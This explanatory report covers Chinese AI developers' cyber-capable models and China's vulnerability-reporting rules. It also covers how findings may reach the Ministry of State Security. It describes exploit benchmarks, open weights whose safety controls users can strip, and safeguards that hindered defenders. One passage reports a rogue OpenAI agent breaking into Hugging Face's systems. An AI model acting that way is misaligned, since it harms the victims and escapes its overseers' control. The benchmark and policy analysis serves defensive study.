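# Chinese AI developers and the state: vulnerability findings and the oversight of cyber-capable models

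## Software flaws, AI models and the Chinese bodies that handle both

Chinese AI developers such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek now build models that can search software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone can use to make software do what its owner did not intend. Some of these models can also write an exploit, the code or procedure that makes use of the flaw. Whether such a finding protects or harms people depends on whether the software's maker or an attacker learns of it first. In China, findings can pass through private security companies, an industry ministry, and a database that belongs to the country's main civilian intelligence service.

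### The life of a vulnerability

A video player might set aside a fixed amount of memory for each frame and never check how long the frame in the file is. An oversized frame then spills into memory that holds something else, and a carefully built one can make the machine run the attacker's instructions. Flaws in such programs can go unnoticed for years. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions to the American model of that name, mentions a flaw in the media library FFmpeg that was sixteen years old when the model found it.

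People find flaws like this by reading code or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program enormous numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities since 2016. But fuzzing is slow. The paper cites a median of 324 days before fuzzing tools reveal a flaw in those projects.

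A crash only suggests a flaw, so the finder next confirms it with a proof of concept, in this case a video file that reliably triggers the fault. Wang, Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, and much longer without a usable proof of concept.

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it to the software's maker first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed period. The embargo is the period when the report is kept from the public. Until the maker issues a fix, the flaw is a zero-day, and everyone who has read the report has information an attacker would pay for. How much that information is worth depends on what the report contains. *China vulnerabilities as a strategic resource* (2024), a study by the French security company Intrinsec, notes that submissions to China's national database include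 proof-of-concept code, which saves the next reader most of the work of confirming the flaw.

Finally the maker publishes a patch, usually with a public notice and a catalogue number. The patch protects only those who install it, and it reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new, as attackers routinely do. Security researchers call a flaw at this stage an N-day, or a one-day.

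Attackers can exploit a flaw both before and after it is patched. Whoever finds it can keep it secret and use it, or sell it. During the embargo, between the report and the patch, anyone who sees the report can do the same, lawfully or not, and defenders have nothing to install. Once the patch is released, attackers try to exploit the flaw before slow users update. The dispute over China's reporting law concerns the embargo. A model that can turn a patch into an attack in an afternoon makes the period after the patch more dangerous for everybody, whatever the law requires.

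### What the benchmarks measure

"Good at hacking" can mean that a model reproduces a flaw someone else has already described, finds one nobody knew about, or builds an exploit. In practice, a model can be good at one of these and not another, and the three benchmarks that developers quote most do not all measure the same ability.

CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. The model gets a short description of an old flaw and the code from before the fix, and it must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. The set holds 1,507 flaws from 188 projects, nearly all of them memory errors in C or C++ programs. Another setting, Level 0, withholds the description to test whether the model can find flaws itself. When the researchers ran agents this way on 431 open-source projects, the agents found 25 zero-days.

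In 2025 the best combinations reproduced about 20% of the flaws. By August 2026 Whitzard, an agent from a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, had reached 91.2%, according to CGAIG's *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026). The team's leader sits on the advisory board of CGAIG, a governance centre, but the ranking comes from CyberGym. Scores that high make it hard to tell strong agents apart on the main task. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), requires agents to find the flaw, trigger it and write the patch in each of 920 cases.

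Building exploits is harder. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that is given a working trigger for a known flaw can go on to run unauthorised code. To succeed, the model must use that access to retrieve a protected secret value. A second AI agent then checks that the model used the intended flaw and not an easier one. The 898 cases come from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. With two hours per case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 solved 4. Standard defences were off in these runs, as were the vendors' safeguards on the American models. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-wrote the paper, but its academic authors designed the test.

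Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object to any single pass mark because a model that crashes a browser poses a very different risk from one that takes it over. They break exploitation into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty line through reading and writing memory at will to running arbitrary code. They tested models on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with every deployed defence switched on. Publicly available models reached the faulty code on nearly every flaw and often crashed the engine, but then stalled. Of these, only GPT-5.5 ran arbitrary code, on one flaw and using OpenAI's own tooling. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran arbitrary code on 18.

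Lee and Brumley also give the model the patch, so ExploitBench directly measures the N-day race. Neither exploit benchmark tests discovery. A company that reports a high CyberGym score has therefore shown little about attacks. Chinese models have narrowed the gap on exploits since GLM-5.1. By Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 solved 130 ExploitGym cases against 247 for Anthropic's Mythos 5, though with six hours rather than two.

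### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, users send requests and receive answers. The company can refuse a request, close an account or change the model at short notice. It can also run trusted access, a scheme that limits the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users.

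When a company publishes a model's weights, it loses control over the published copy. Users run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't see what they do with it or switch it off. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out that users can also remove the safety controls or retrain the model for a specific task. The developer can delete its original, but nobody can recall the copies.

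A model's size partly limits who can run it. Moonshot's open Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Chinese national research centre for industrial-control security (工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心). Stored at four bits each, the parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can handle. A company, a state agency or a well-funded criminal group could rent machines large enough to run the model.

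### Developers, security teams and agencies

Z.ai makes the GLM models and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Moonshot makes Kimi. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model with open weights in April, according to the same bulletin's April issue. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, trains the Qwen models, and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, trains Hunyuan. Open release is central to the Chinese industry's reach. In July the state planning commission put worldwide downloads of Chinese models above 10 billion, though one user can account for many downloads.

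Domestic security teams work alongside the developers. They include security companies, company laboratories and university groups that find or check vulnerabilities, such as the Fudan team behind Whitzard and the large security company 360. *China's 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that 360 uses AI to look for flaws in widely used applications. Several Chinese firms, including 360, say their models equal the best American ones for this work, which Infosecurity Magazine rightly reports as a claim.

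Five ministries and agencies and one technical team matter here, and their acronyms are easy to confuse.

| Body | Role | Vulnerability database |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates public AI services | |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Receives the reports that the 2021 vulnerability rules require | NVDB |
| Ministry of Public Security | Runs the police | |
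| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Administers controls on the export of technology | |
| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Main civilian intelligence service | CNNVD |
| CNCERT/CC | National computer emergency team | CNVD |

The CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued the 2021 vulnerability rules, according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. MIIT's database provides a public service as well as receiving reports. In March 2026, for example, it published safety advice on OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, according to that month's industrial-control bulletin.

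CNNVD draws the most suspicion because of its operator, CNITSEC, an evaluation centre that the Wikipedia article *China National Vulnerability Database* identifies as the 13th Bureau of the MSS. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, also says the MSS manages the database, and adds that contributors are offered money, certificates, honorary titles and better access to government contracts.

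The sourcing for CNVD is thinner. VPNCentral's *China's CNVD CNNVD Databases Create Vulnerability Disclosure Gaps* names CNCERT/CC as its operator, but also wrongly says that a private security company runs CNNVD. Duo's *How security flaws became a national resource in China* reports researchers' finding that MIIT shares its vulnerability data with CNCERT/CC, so the databases are not isolated from one another.

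Because ties to the state are so common, "government-linked" here means that a team has a documented tie, such as ownership, a contract or a formal support role for one of the state databases. Being Chinese is not enough, and neither is a legal duty that applies to every company in the same position. The label does not show that a team has passed flaws to intelligence officers. A laboratory at a state university qualifies through ownership even if it has never done so.

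### From Mythos Preview to the minister's warning

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave a group of mostly American companies access for defensive work. Chinese security specialists took the announcement seriously. One researcher, speaking under a pseudonym in an interview that ChinaTalk translated, thought the main effect would be to let unskilled people mount serious attacks, and therefore considered it sensible to let big companies get access first.

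Analysts at the consulting firm IDC in China were more critical. They argued that Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies run much of the same open-source software that Mythos was searching, yet Chinese vendors were "completely excluded" from the group that would hear of the flaws and fixes early. The worry that an embargo lets foreigners learn of a flaw first exists in China as well as in Washington.

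Chinese models were catching up. In June two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities, a separate task from building exploits. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that month that AI would dramatically speed up cyber threats within months. Observers disagreed about how large the American lead still was. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who put it at six to nine months, and a company founder who thought China lacked the chips and data to compete at all.

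On 13 September Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published an article in the CAC's magazine listing six risks from AI. The first was political subversion through fake media and the second was cyberattack. In the version carried by the financial site 金融界, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), Chen writes that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a new stage in which vulnerability discovery becomes industrial and AI fights AI. He says some states and organisations can now find flaws in bulk and chain them into attacks automatically, which puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

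Chen's remedies, as summarised in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险：系统影响政治安全环境*, include a supervision platform for AI safety, better early warning and fixing security holes promptly. The cyber passage names no Chinese model, although GLM-5.3 had appeared a month earlier. A Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, judged that Chen saw the dangers mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty and foreign threats. That seems fair, but the cyber threat he describes is real. Programmers in California said they had used AI to build a worm capable of compromising millions of WeChat accounts, according to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News.

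Chen's ministry runs CNNVD. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the security company SentinelOne, says arrangements like this mean that Chinese law delivers flaws to the security services. In an interview with The Record, he compared them to making every American company report its findings to CISA, the civilian cyber agency, and then telling the CIA and the NSA to partner with CISA on the database. Z.ai presents its work as defence and argues that small security teams and open-source projects should have the same tools as large firms. MOFCOM's Announcement 48, issued on 16 October 2026, proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies on the basis that a state should keep control of such capability, and developers have had to respond. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their most capable cyber functions to approved users, and the American and British governments have set up testing for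 models of that kind. A separate dispute, which affects all the others, is whether Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it thought too dangerous.

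## The view that Chinese law delivers AI-found flaws to the security services

Until 2021, the Chinese state relied on voluntary reports of software flaws, and a company could fix a flaw in its own product without telling any agency. Cary and Del Rosso argue that the 2021 vulnerability rules ended this voluntary system. Companies must now report such flaws to MIIT within two days. MIIT passes the reports on, and an MSS office belongs to a group that can read them. Cary and Del Rosso describe the result as "near total collection of software vulnerabilities discovered in China".

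Proponents of this view trace the policy to 2017, when the Ministry of Public Security barred Chinese researchers from travelling to foreign hacking contests, where they had won large prizes for flaws in widely used products. The chief executive of 360 called flaws "important strategic resources" that ought to stay in China. The state also took an early interest in automation. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) describes government-backed contests for tools that find, patch and exploit flaws automatically. The same executive called this technology an "assassin's mace", a weapon that offsets a stronger opponent's advantage. On this view, the reporting rules and AI bug-hunting serve one policy of finding more flaws and keeping them in China until the state has seen them.

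Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, applied the argument to AI in April 2026, after 360 claimed that its AI system had found close to 1,000 flaws. According to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*, 360 said the system had contributed to about half of the flaws the company found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest that it won. It also said the system took minutes to find a critical flaw in Microsoft Office that had gone unnoticed for about eight years. Some of this is doubtful, because Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with finding a Windows flaw that 360 claimed.

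Benincasa rates 360's system below Mythos, but he thinks the comparison may matter less than the law. In his view, the law channels the work of China's best researchers to state intelligence and gives China an advantage over democracies. If he is right, a faster way of finding flaws would give the intelligence services more of them.

### What the 2021 rules require

The rules apply to product providers, network operators and finders, and much of the confusion about the rules comes from mixing up these groups. Providers supply hardware or software. Network operators own or run networks. Garrigues' *China sets new rules security vulnerability network products* takes this to include most companies, since most have an internal network. Finders are the people and organisations that discover, collect or publish flaws.

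Article 4 forbids everyone from using flaws to endanger networks and from illegally collecting, selling or publishing information about them. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* left the word "illegally" out of its summary, which made it sound as if China had outlawed private bug-hunting. Article 5 requires providers, operators and the platforms that collect flaws to keep a channel open for receiving reports and to store the logs for at least six months, as HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* sets out.

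Article 6 encourages, but does not require, anyone who finds a flaw to tell the provider. The finder may also report it to the state. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a guide by Duan and Xie, two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, lists four state databases that the rules recommend for these reports. They belong to MIIT, CNCERT/CC, CNITSEC and a notification centre that works with the police. CNITSEC is the intelligence ministry's evaluation centre, so the rules openly invite people to send flaws to that ministry's database, though under the centre's name.

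Article 7 requires a provider that discovers or learns of a flaw in its products to verify it, assess the damage it could do and report it to MIIT's platform within two days, which English-language accounts usually give as 48 hours. The provider must also repair the flaw promptly, warn users where they need to act, and tell the supplier of any faulty component. Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, ties these duties to flaws in the provider's own products. MIIT's cybersecurity bureau (2021) also places the deadline on product providers in *防范网络安全重大风险 保障国家网络安全*, an official question-and-answer on the rules.

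Intrinsec, which wrongly names CNNVD as the recipient, says the report must describe the flaw's technical characteristics, the threat it poses and its impact. A skilled reader can learn from such a description where to look for the flaw, but it does not provide working attack code.

Network operators have to verify and repair flaws in their own systems, but Duan and Xie list no duty for them to report those flaws to MIIT. In Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), however, lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda apply the two-day deadline to operators as well. Since nearly every company is an operator, Fangda's reading would require companies to report flaws even in software they only use. The ministry's own explanation favours Duan and Xie's narrower reading, but a cautious company has good reason to follow Fangda's.

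Finders have no deadline, but Article 9 restricts what they can do with a flaw. They may not publish it before the provider has dealt with it. A finder who thinks the public should know sooner must assess the matter jointly with the provider and report to MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which then handle publication. Finders may not publish details of flaws in systems that an operator is using. When they do publish a flaw, they must release the remedy at the same time and may not exaggerate the danger. During major national events, they need the Ministry of Public Security's consent to publish.

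The article also bans the release of programs and tools made specifically for attacks. Cary and Del Rosso treat this as a ban on publishing any proof of concept. The wording in Duan and Xie's table is narrower and does not obviously cover a file that merely crashes a video player, though few researchers will want to test the difference in court.

Finders may not give unpublished information about a flaw to overseas organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. Without that exception, coordinated disclosure to Microsoft or Google would be illegal. The Chinese term for "overseas", 境外, also covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so a researcher in Shanghai could not discuss an unpublished flaw with a colleague at a Hong Kong university.

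The rules take their penalties from the Cybersecurity Law, which the legislature amended in October 2025. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the version in force since January. A provider that fails to report a flaw first gets a warning and an order to correct the failure. If it refuses, or harm follows, the fine is between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan, and the manager in charge pays up to 100,000 more. If critical infrastructure loses its main functions as a result, the fine can reach 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million. Finders who break the publication rules risk fines of up to 1 million yuan in serious cases, ten times the ceiling in Duan and Xie's 2021 table, and the authorities can close their websites or revoke their licences. The rules do not require finders to report flaws.

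### From MIIT to the MSS

The rules send company reports to MIIT, an industry ministry, so the critics have to show how those reports could reach spies. Cary and Del Rosso point out that the next step is in Article 7, which requires MIIT's platform to share what it receives with CNCERT/CC and the police ministry's notification centre.

The charter of CNCERT/CC's database, CNVD, provides for sending vulnerability data to "technology collaboration organisations", which are supposed to build it into security products. Cary and Del Rosso found that these organisations include the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau, the bureau behind CNITSEC. Other members are Beijing Topsec, a Chinese military contractor linked to the hack of the American insurer Anthem, and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches attack and defence in long-running intrusions. A company in Shenzhen that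 reports a flaw to MIIT may therefore be informing an intelligence office in Beijing, even if it has never dealt with the MSS.

This is the strongest part of the case, because it rests on a regulation, a charter and a membership list, all of which others can check. Cary and Del Rosso could not follow a single report from a company to the MSS. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can open MIIT's database, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. They also could not establish how quickly reports move between the databases. Speed matters because flaws, as Cary and Del Rosso point out, lose their value quickly, and a report that reaches the MSS after the patch is much less useful to it.

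Sharing is official policy. In its 2021 explanation, MIIT's bureau promised to exchange information with other vulnerability platforms and databases, which it did not name. The agencies also draw on some of the same companies. Of 103 companies on the membership lists of MIIT's databases, 48 also contribute to CNNVD, so they would deal with both ministries even if the ministries never exchanged information.

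CNVD published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso take the drop as a sign that MIIT is not telling manufacturers about flaws, because manufacturers who knew would issue patches and the flaws would then appear in CNVD. They also cite one foreign company that reported its own flaws to MIIT's industrial database, received no reports about its products in return, and saw reports from China fall sharply.

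This evidence is weaker. Intrinsec attributes the same decline to fewer submissions to CNVD, which would be unsurprising once companies had to report to MIIT instead. The anonymous company's experience is troubling, but it is only one case. The figures show that CNVD now publishes fewer flaws, but they do not show who reads the unpublished ones.

### The companies that supply CNNVD

CNNVD, the MSS vulnerability database, gets flaws more directly from security companies it recruits as "technical support units". A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. It must also respond quickly when CNNVD asks for help and give early warning of at least ten critical flaws that it sees attackers using. Companies in the two lower tiers have lighter versions of these duties.

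CNNVD had 15 support units in 2016 and 151 in 2023. Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the published membership requirements that these companies employ at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers and supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. The real totals could be much higher. The figures don't separate flaws that were still unpatched from the rest. CNNVD's public entries cite open sources and never name a support unit, so outsiders can't see what the companies delivered.

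The quotas work out at fewer than two flaws per researcher per year, which looks modest beside what AI systems can supposedly do. Gallagher also reports 360's claimed total, which is about half the combined yearly minimum for all 151 companies and nearly 30 times the top-tier quota. Even if most of that total were padding, a company with a good model could meet its quota in a few weeks. The quota sets only a minimum, so the company might not send CNNVD everything else it found.

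Intrinsec tested CNNVD's submission process in 2024 with an invented flaw. In its instructions, CNNVD asks for the complete process of exploiting the flaw and promises higher rewards for fuller information. Its staff can report within 24 hours whether they have reproduced the flaw. Intrinsec considers the attempt to reproduce flaws proof of malicious intent. That goes too far, because anyone who receives a bug report has to check that the bug is real. But the instructions mean CNNVD can receive something much closer to a working exploit than the description that Article 7 requires for MIIT. Companies supply this more useful material to the MSS through a programme they applied to join.

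CNITSEC has built a similar platform for sharing information about attacks. CNITSEC's charter for it, *国家网络威胁信息汇聚共享技术平台（CNTISP）企业参与章程*, invites domestic security companies to share suspicious activity so that they can hunt together for long-running intrusions. The platform's stated purpose is defensive, and a country under constant attack has good reason to want one, but the people who defend Chinese networks report to the same ministry as those who might attack foreign ones.

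Alongside these arrangements, the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to cooperate with the intelligence agencies. It sets up no channel for vulnerability reports and contains no two-day deadline, but under it a finder whom the 2021 rules merely encourage to report would have little legal ground for refusing a request from the MSS. Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law similarly requires network operators to give technical support to police and state security agencies that are lawfully protecting national security or investigating crimes.

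The duty in these clauses is a good reason to doubt that a Chinese company could promise to keep a finding from the MSS, but it is not evidence that the MSS has asked for any particular finding. Neither Intrinsec nor Cary and Del Rosso cites a case in which an officer used the intelligence law to obtain a flaw, perhaps because the voluntary channels made that unnecessary. Critics sometimes overstate the clauses' reach, writing as if they made every Chinese programmer an informant. Intrinsec describes a population at the total service of its government.

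### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

The best-known test of enforcement came within four months of the rules taking effect. The Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, maintains Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep logs. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported to Apache that an attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a certain line of text. The flaw became public in December, and organisations worldwide rushed to patch it. MIIT then suspended Alibaba Cloud as a partner in its information-sharing platform for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

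This is odd on the narrow reading of the rules, because Alibaba Cloud had found a flaw in another company's product and told the maker, as Article 6 encourages. The maker is also the only overseas party that Article 9 allows a finder to tell. Cary and Del Rosso mention the case in a note and conclude that researchers "seem" to have a duty to report flaws in other companies' code too.

The sanction may have a narrower explanation. Alibaba Cloud sells software and cloud services, and if any of its products contained Log4j, it was also a provider under Article 7 and had two days to report. Or MIIT may have been enforcing the terms of its partnership with the company. The sanction fits that explanation best, because the ministry suspended a membership rather than imposing a fine under the Cybersecurity Law.

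MIIT publicly punished one of the country's largest technology companies after it had followed normal international practice. A security firm that finds a serious flaw in foreign software today would be unwise to rely on the distinction between the software's maker and the flaw's finder. The case therefore supports Cary and Del Rosso on how large companies are likely to behave, but it leaves the legal question open. It is weaker evidence about university laboratories and researchers working alone, who have no partnership to lose.

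### A worked example: a flaw in the Linux kernel

Suppose a security firm in Beijing downloads an open-weight model and runs it overnight on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. The model lists 40 suspected flaws, and an engineer confirms that one of them would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The firm's legal duties then depend on its other lines of business.

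| The firm's position | What follows |
|---|---|
| It only finds flaws | The rules encourage it to tell the kernel's maintainers and the state, but compel neither |
| It sells a product that contains the kernel, such as a firewall | It must report to MIIT within two days and tell the maintainers |
| It runs its own Linux servers | It must repair them; lawyers disagree on whether it must also report |
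| It is a CNNVD support unit | It has an annual quota to fill, and the flaw is a natural candidate |

A large security firm will often fit every row. It would struggle to avoid the deadline by arguing that its firewall department didn't know about a flaw its research department had found. In practice, it would probably report to MIIT. If it reported to CNNVD, it would do so because of its membership and the promise of a reward.

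The two days in Article 7 start when a provider discovers a flaw or learns of one, a rule presumably written with human discoverers in mind. A model's raw output mixes real flaws with false alarms. Since the article also requires verification, it is more sensible to start the two days when the engineer confirms a flaw than when the model flags it. But that leaves 39 suspected flaws unconfirmed, some of them probably real, and the rules set no limit on how long a firm may leave them unchecked.

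The model's developer has few duties. It doesn't make Linux, and it never learns of the flaw because the firm runs the model from downloaded weights.

If the firm had used the developer's online service instead, the conversation about the flaw could be in the developer's records. The 2021 rules impose no special duty on a company whose tool finds a flaw for a customer. If the developer sells a product that contains the kernel and learns of the flaw, Article 7 would apply to it as to any provider. Otherwise the developer has only the general duty to assist the security agencies, which could matter a good deal if they asked for those records.

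The kernel's maintainers are volunteers and company employees in many countries. The Beijing firm may write to them because they make the product. It is unclear whether they are also "providers" who must tell MIIT, since the kernel is free and no single company supplies it. A maintainer in Hamburg can ignore the question, but one who works for a company in Shenzhen may need legal advice.

Linux also reaches users through distributors such as Red Hat, and maintainers often warn these companies privately before a fix becomes public. The exception in Article 9 covers the provider of the product, but the rules are unclear on whether it also covers every foreign company that ships a copy of the kernel. The cautious course for the Beijing firm is therefore to tell only the maintainers and let them warn the distributors.

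The example shows a gap in the argument that the rules capture nearly every flaw. Microsoft does business in China, so when a Chinese researcher reports a flaw in Office to the company, Article 7 arguably obliges it to tell MIIT. Beijing could not realistically enforce such a duty on foreign maintainers of open-source software. To learn of flaws in the open-source code that AI models search most easily, the state depends much more on the finder's other business, on CNNVD's quotas and on the memory of what happened to Alibaba Cloud.

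### Replies to the critics

Many critics describe a broader law than the one China passed. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, claims that companies and researchers must submit all the flaws they discover. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) applies the duty to any flaw found in China, and The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'* applies it to any coding flaw known to a business there. SecurityWeek's account of Benincasa's argument also applies the duty to researchers.

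These accounts are wrong to say that people who find flaws must report them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Cary and Del Rosso concede that independent researchers are "not expressly required" to do so. Their better argument is that a researcher who wants a flaw fixed has to tell the vendor, which must then report it to the ministry. This argument holds for any vendor that obeys the rules.

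Some foreign companies may not obey the law. Intrinsec suspects that the largest American companies fix flaws without reporting them or send incomplete information, and that Beijing hesitates to punish them because of their economic weight, but it offers no evidence for this. Cary and Del Rosso found a handful of foreign companies on a list of those submitting flaws in their own industrial products, so at least some comply, though the extent of compliance is unknown.

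A defender of the system can also cite Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law, which allows the authorities to use information they obtain while protecting networks only for that purpose. Article 74 provides for discipline if they misuse it. On paper, passing a company's report to a hacking team would break the law. But the state would have to discipline itself, in secret, over work it had presumably ordered. Intelligence officers might also argue that breaking into a foreign network helps to keep Chinese ones safe. Article 32 is evidence against the claim that Chinese law openly orders offensive use, but it gives a foreign software maker little protection.

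MIIT has a defensive reason for wanting the reports. Its bureau argued in 2021 that news of a flaw spreads quickly and exposes large numbers of users, and that some collection platforms had been publishing flaws without permission. Cary and Del Rosso accept part of this. If Chinese security companies can read the reports in MIIT's database, they can write rules that detect an attack before a patch exists, and defenders in the United States have no equivalent. But Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies have this access, and they doubt that a government can do much with an early report. They cite figures from the security company Mandiant showing that the average time between report and patch was nine days in 2018 and 2019. They conclude that collection on this scale makes more sense for attack than for defence.

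That inference is weaker than their account of how the reports are passed on. Nine days was an average, and industrial equipment or hospital systems can stay unpatched for months, so warning their operators is valuable. An AI system that finds hundreds of flaws at once could also lengthen the wait, because maintainers still have to read the reports and fix the flaws. Longer waits would make early knowledge of a flaw more useful to both defenders and spies.

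Foreign vendors might also hear less from Chinese researchers for reasons other than Chinese law. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) examined how legal conditions affect the supply of vulnerability research. According to Cary and Del Rosso's summary, it found that specific Chinese firms reported far fewer flaws after the United States put them on its trade blacklist, and this drop came before the 2021 rules.

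The hardest objection for the critics is that access to a report doesn't prove its use in an attack. Cary and Del Rosso answer that hacking organisations with access to CNVD's reports would be negligent not to use them, which is persuasive as an account of how intelligence services think. Recorded Future goes further and concludes that the rules, together with the Data Security Law, likely help to sustain one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws. Both arguments are based on what the MSS could do and would want to do. To show that the MSS used a particular reported flaw, someone would have to match the dates of the report and the attack, as Recorded Future tried to do for CNNVD in 2017.

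The critics have so far offered less evidence than that about flaws found by AI. Benincasa relies on 360's claims about its system and an account of the law. Neither shows that 360 sent any of the flaws to the MSS or that any reached a hacking team. A foreign vendor can still reasonably plan for the possibility, because the routes exist and the vendor cannot know who has read the report.

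## The view that Chinese developers and security teams disclose flaws for defence

Z.ai has answered suspicions like these by publishing some of its own records. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, which it considered so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it planned to spend two more weeks on safety work before publishing the weights. That day it also opened a public ledger of vulnerabilities that its models and several Chinese security teams had found in open-source software. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote on X, as quoted in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Its co-founder Tang Jie called the model "ready for cyber defense", according to KrASIA.

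The best evidence for this view is an American company's use of a Chinese model to investigate an attack. In July 2026 a rogue OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York firm that hosts open models. Axios reports that safeguards on the leading American models hindered Hugging Face's investigation, so the company used Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 instead. Investigators have to give a model the attacker's code, and a filter that looks for attack code can't easily distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

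The episode shows that refusals can hinder defenders. It is weaker evidence that a model's weights have to be public, because a closed model could have done the same job if its developer had approved Hugging Face for trusted access in time.

### The release of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 has the same 753-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, all the improvement came from post-training, the stage in which a developer trains a model further on tasks after it has learned from a large amount of text. Z.ai calls the model's cyber ability "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected. But Axios reports that the company also had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, so Z.ai was training it to get better at this work, even if the speed of the improvement may well have been a surprise.

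Accounts of the launch differ on who could use the model at first. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a repost of a WIRED article, describes a limited release to trusted partners. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* says customers could already reach the model through Z.ai's coding products and API. Both are probably partly right, because eWeek describes a tiered scheme in which only vetted security partners got the sensitive exploit functions, which would leave the rest of the model open to ordinary customers. People were therefore using the model while its weights were delayed.

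The partner scheme was open to organisations in AI, research and technology as well as cybersecurity, according to a third party's copy of the application form on the Hugging Face page *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*.

According to Baptista and Chen at Reuters, Z.ai told the press that it screens risky requests, monitors what the model does and has trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring take place on the company's servers, so they don't cover downloaded copies, and neither does trusted access. Those copies keep only the training, and Axios reports that Z.ai admits it cannot control how people modify or use them.

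Z.ai has since published the weights, and the *GLM-5.3* card shows about 410,000 downloads in a month. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the delay a temporary guardrail and contrasts it with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable cyber models.

Gabriel Wagner, who researches AI governance at Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, takes a more favourable view. In Baptista and Chen's report, he says that, as far as he knows, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. He thinks this shows that Chinese developers are becoming more sophisticated about the risks of open weights. He also compares the programme to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted scheme for defenders, but "with Chinese characteristics", because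 Z.ai treats openness as an asset.

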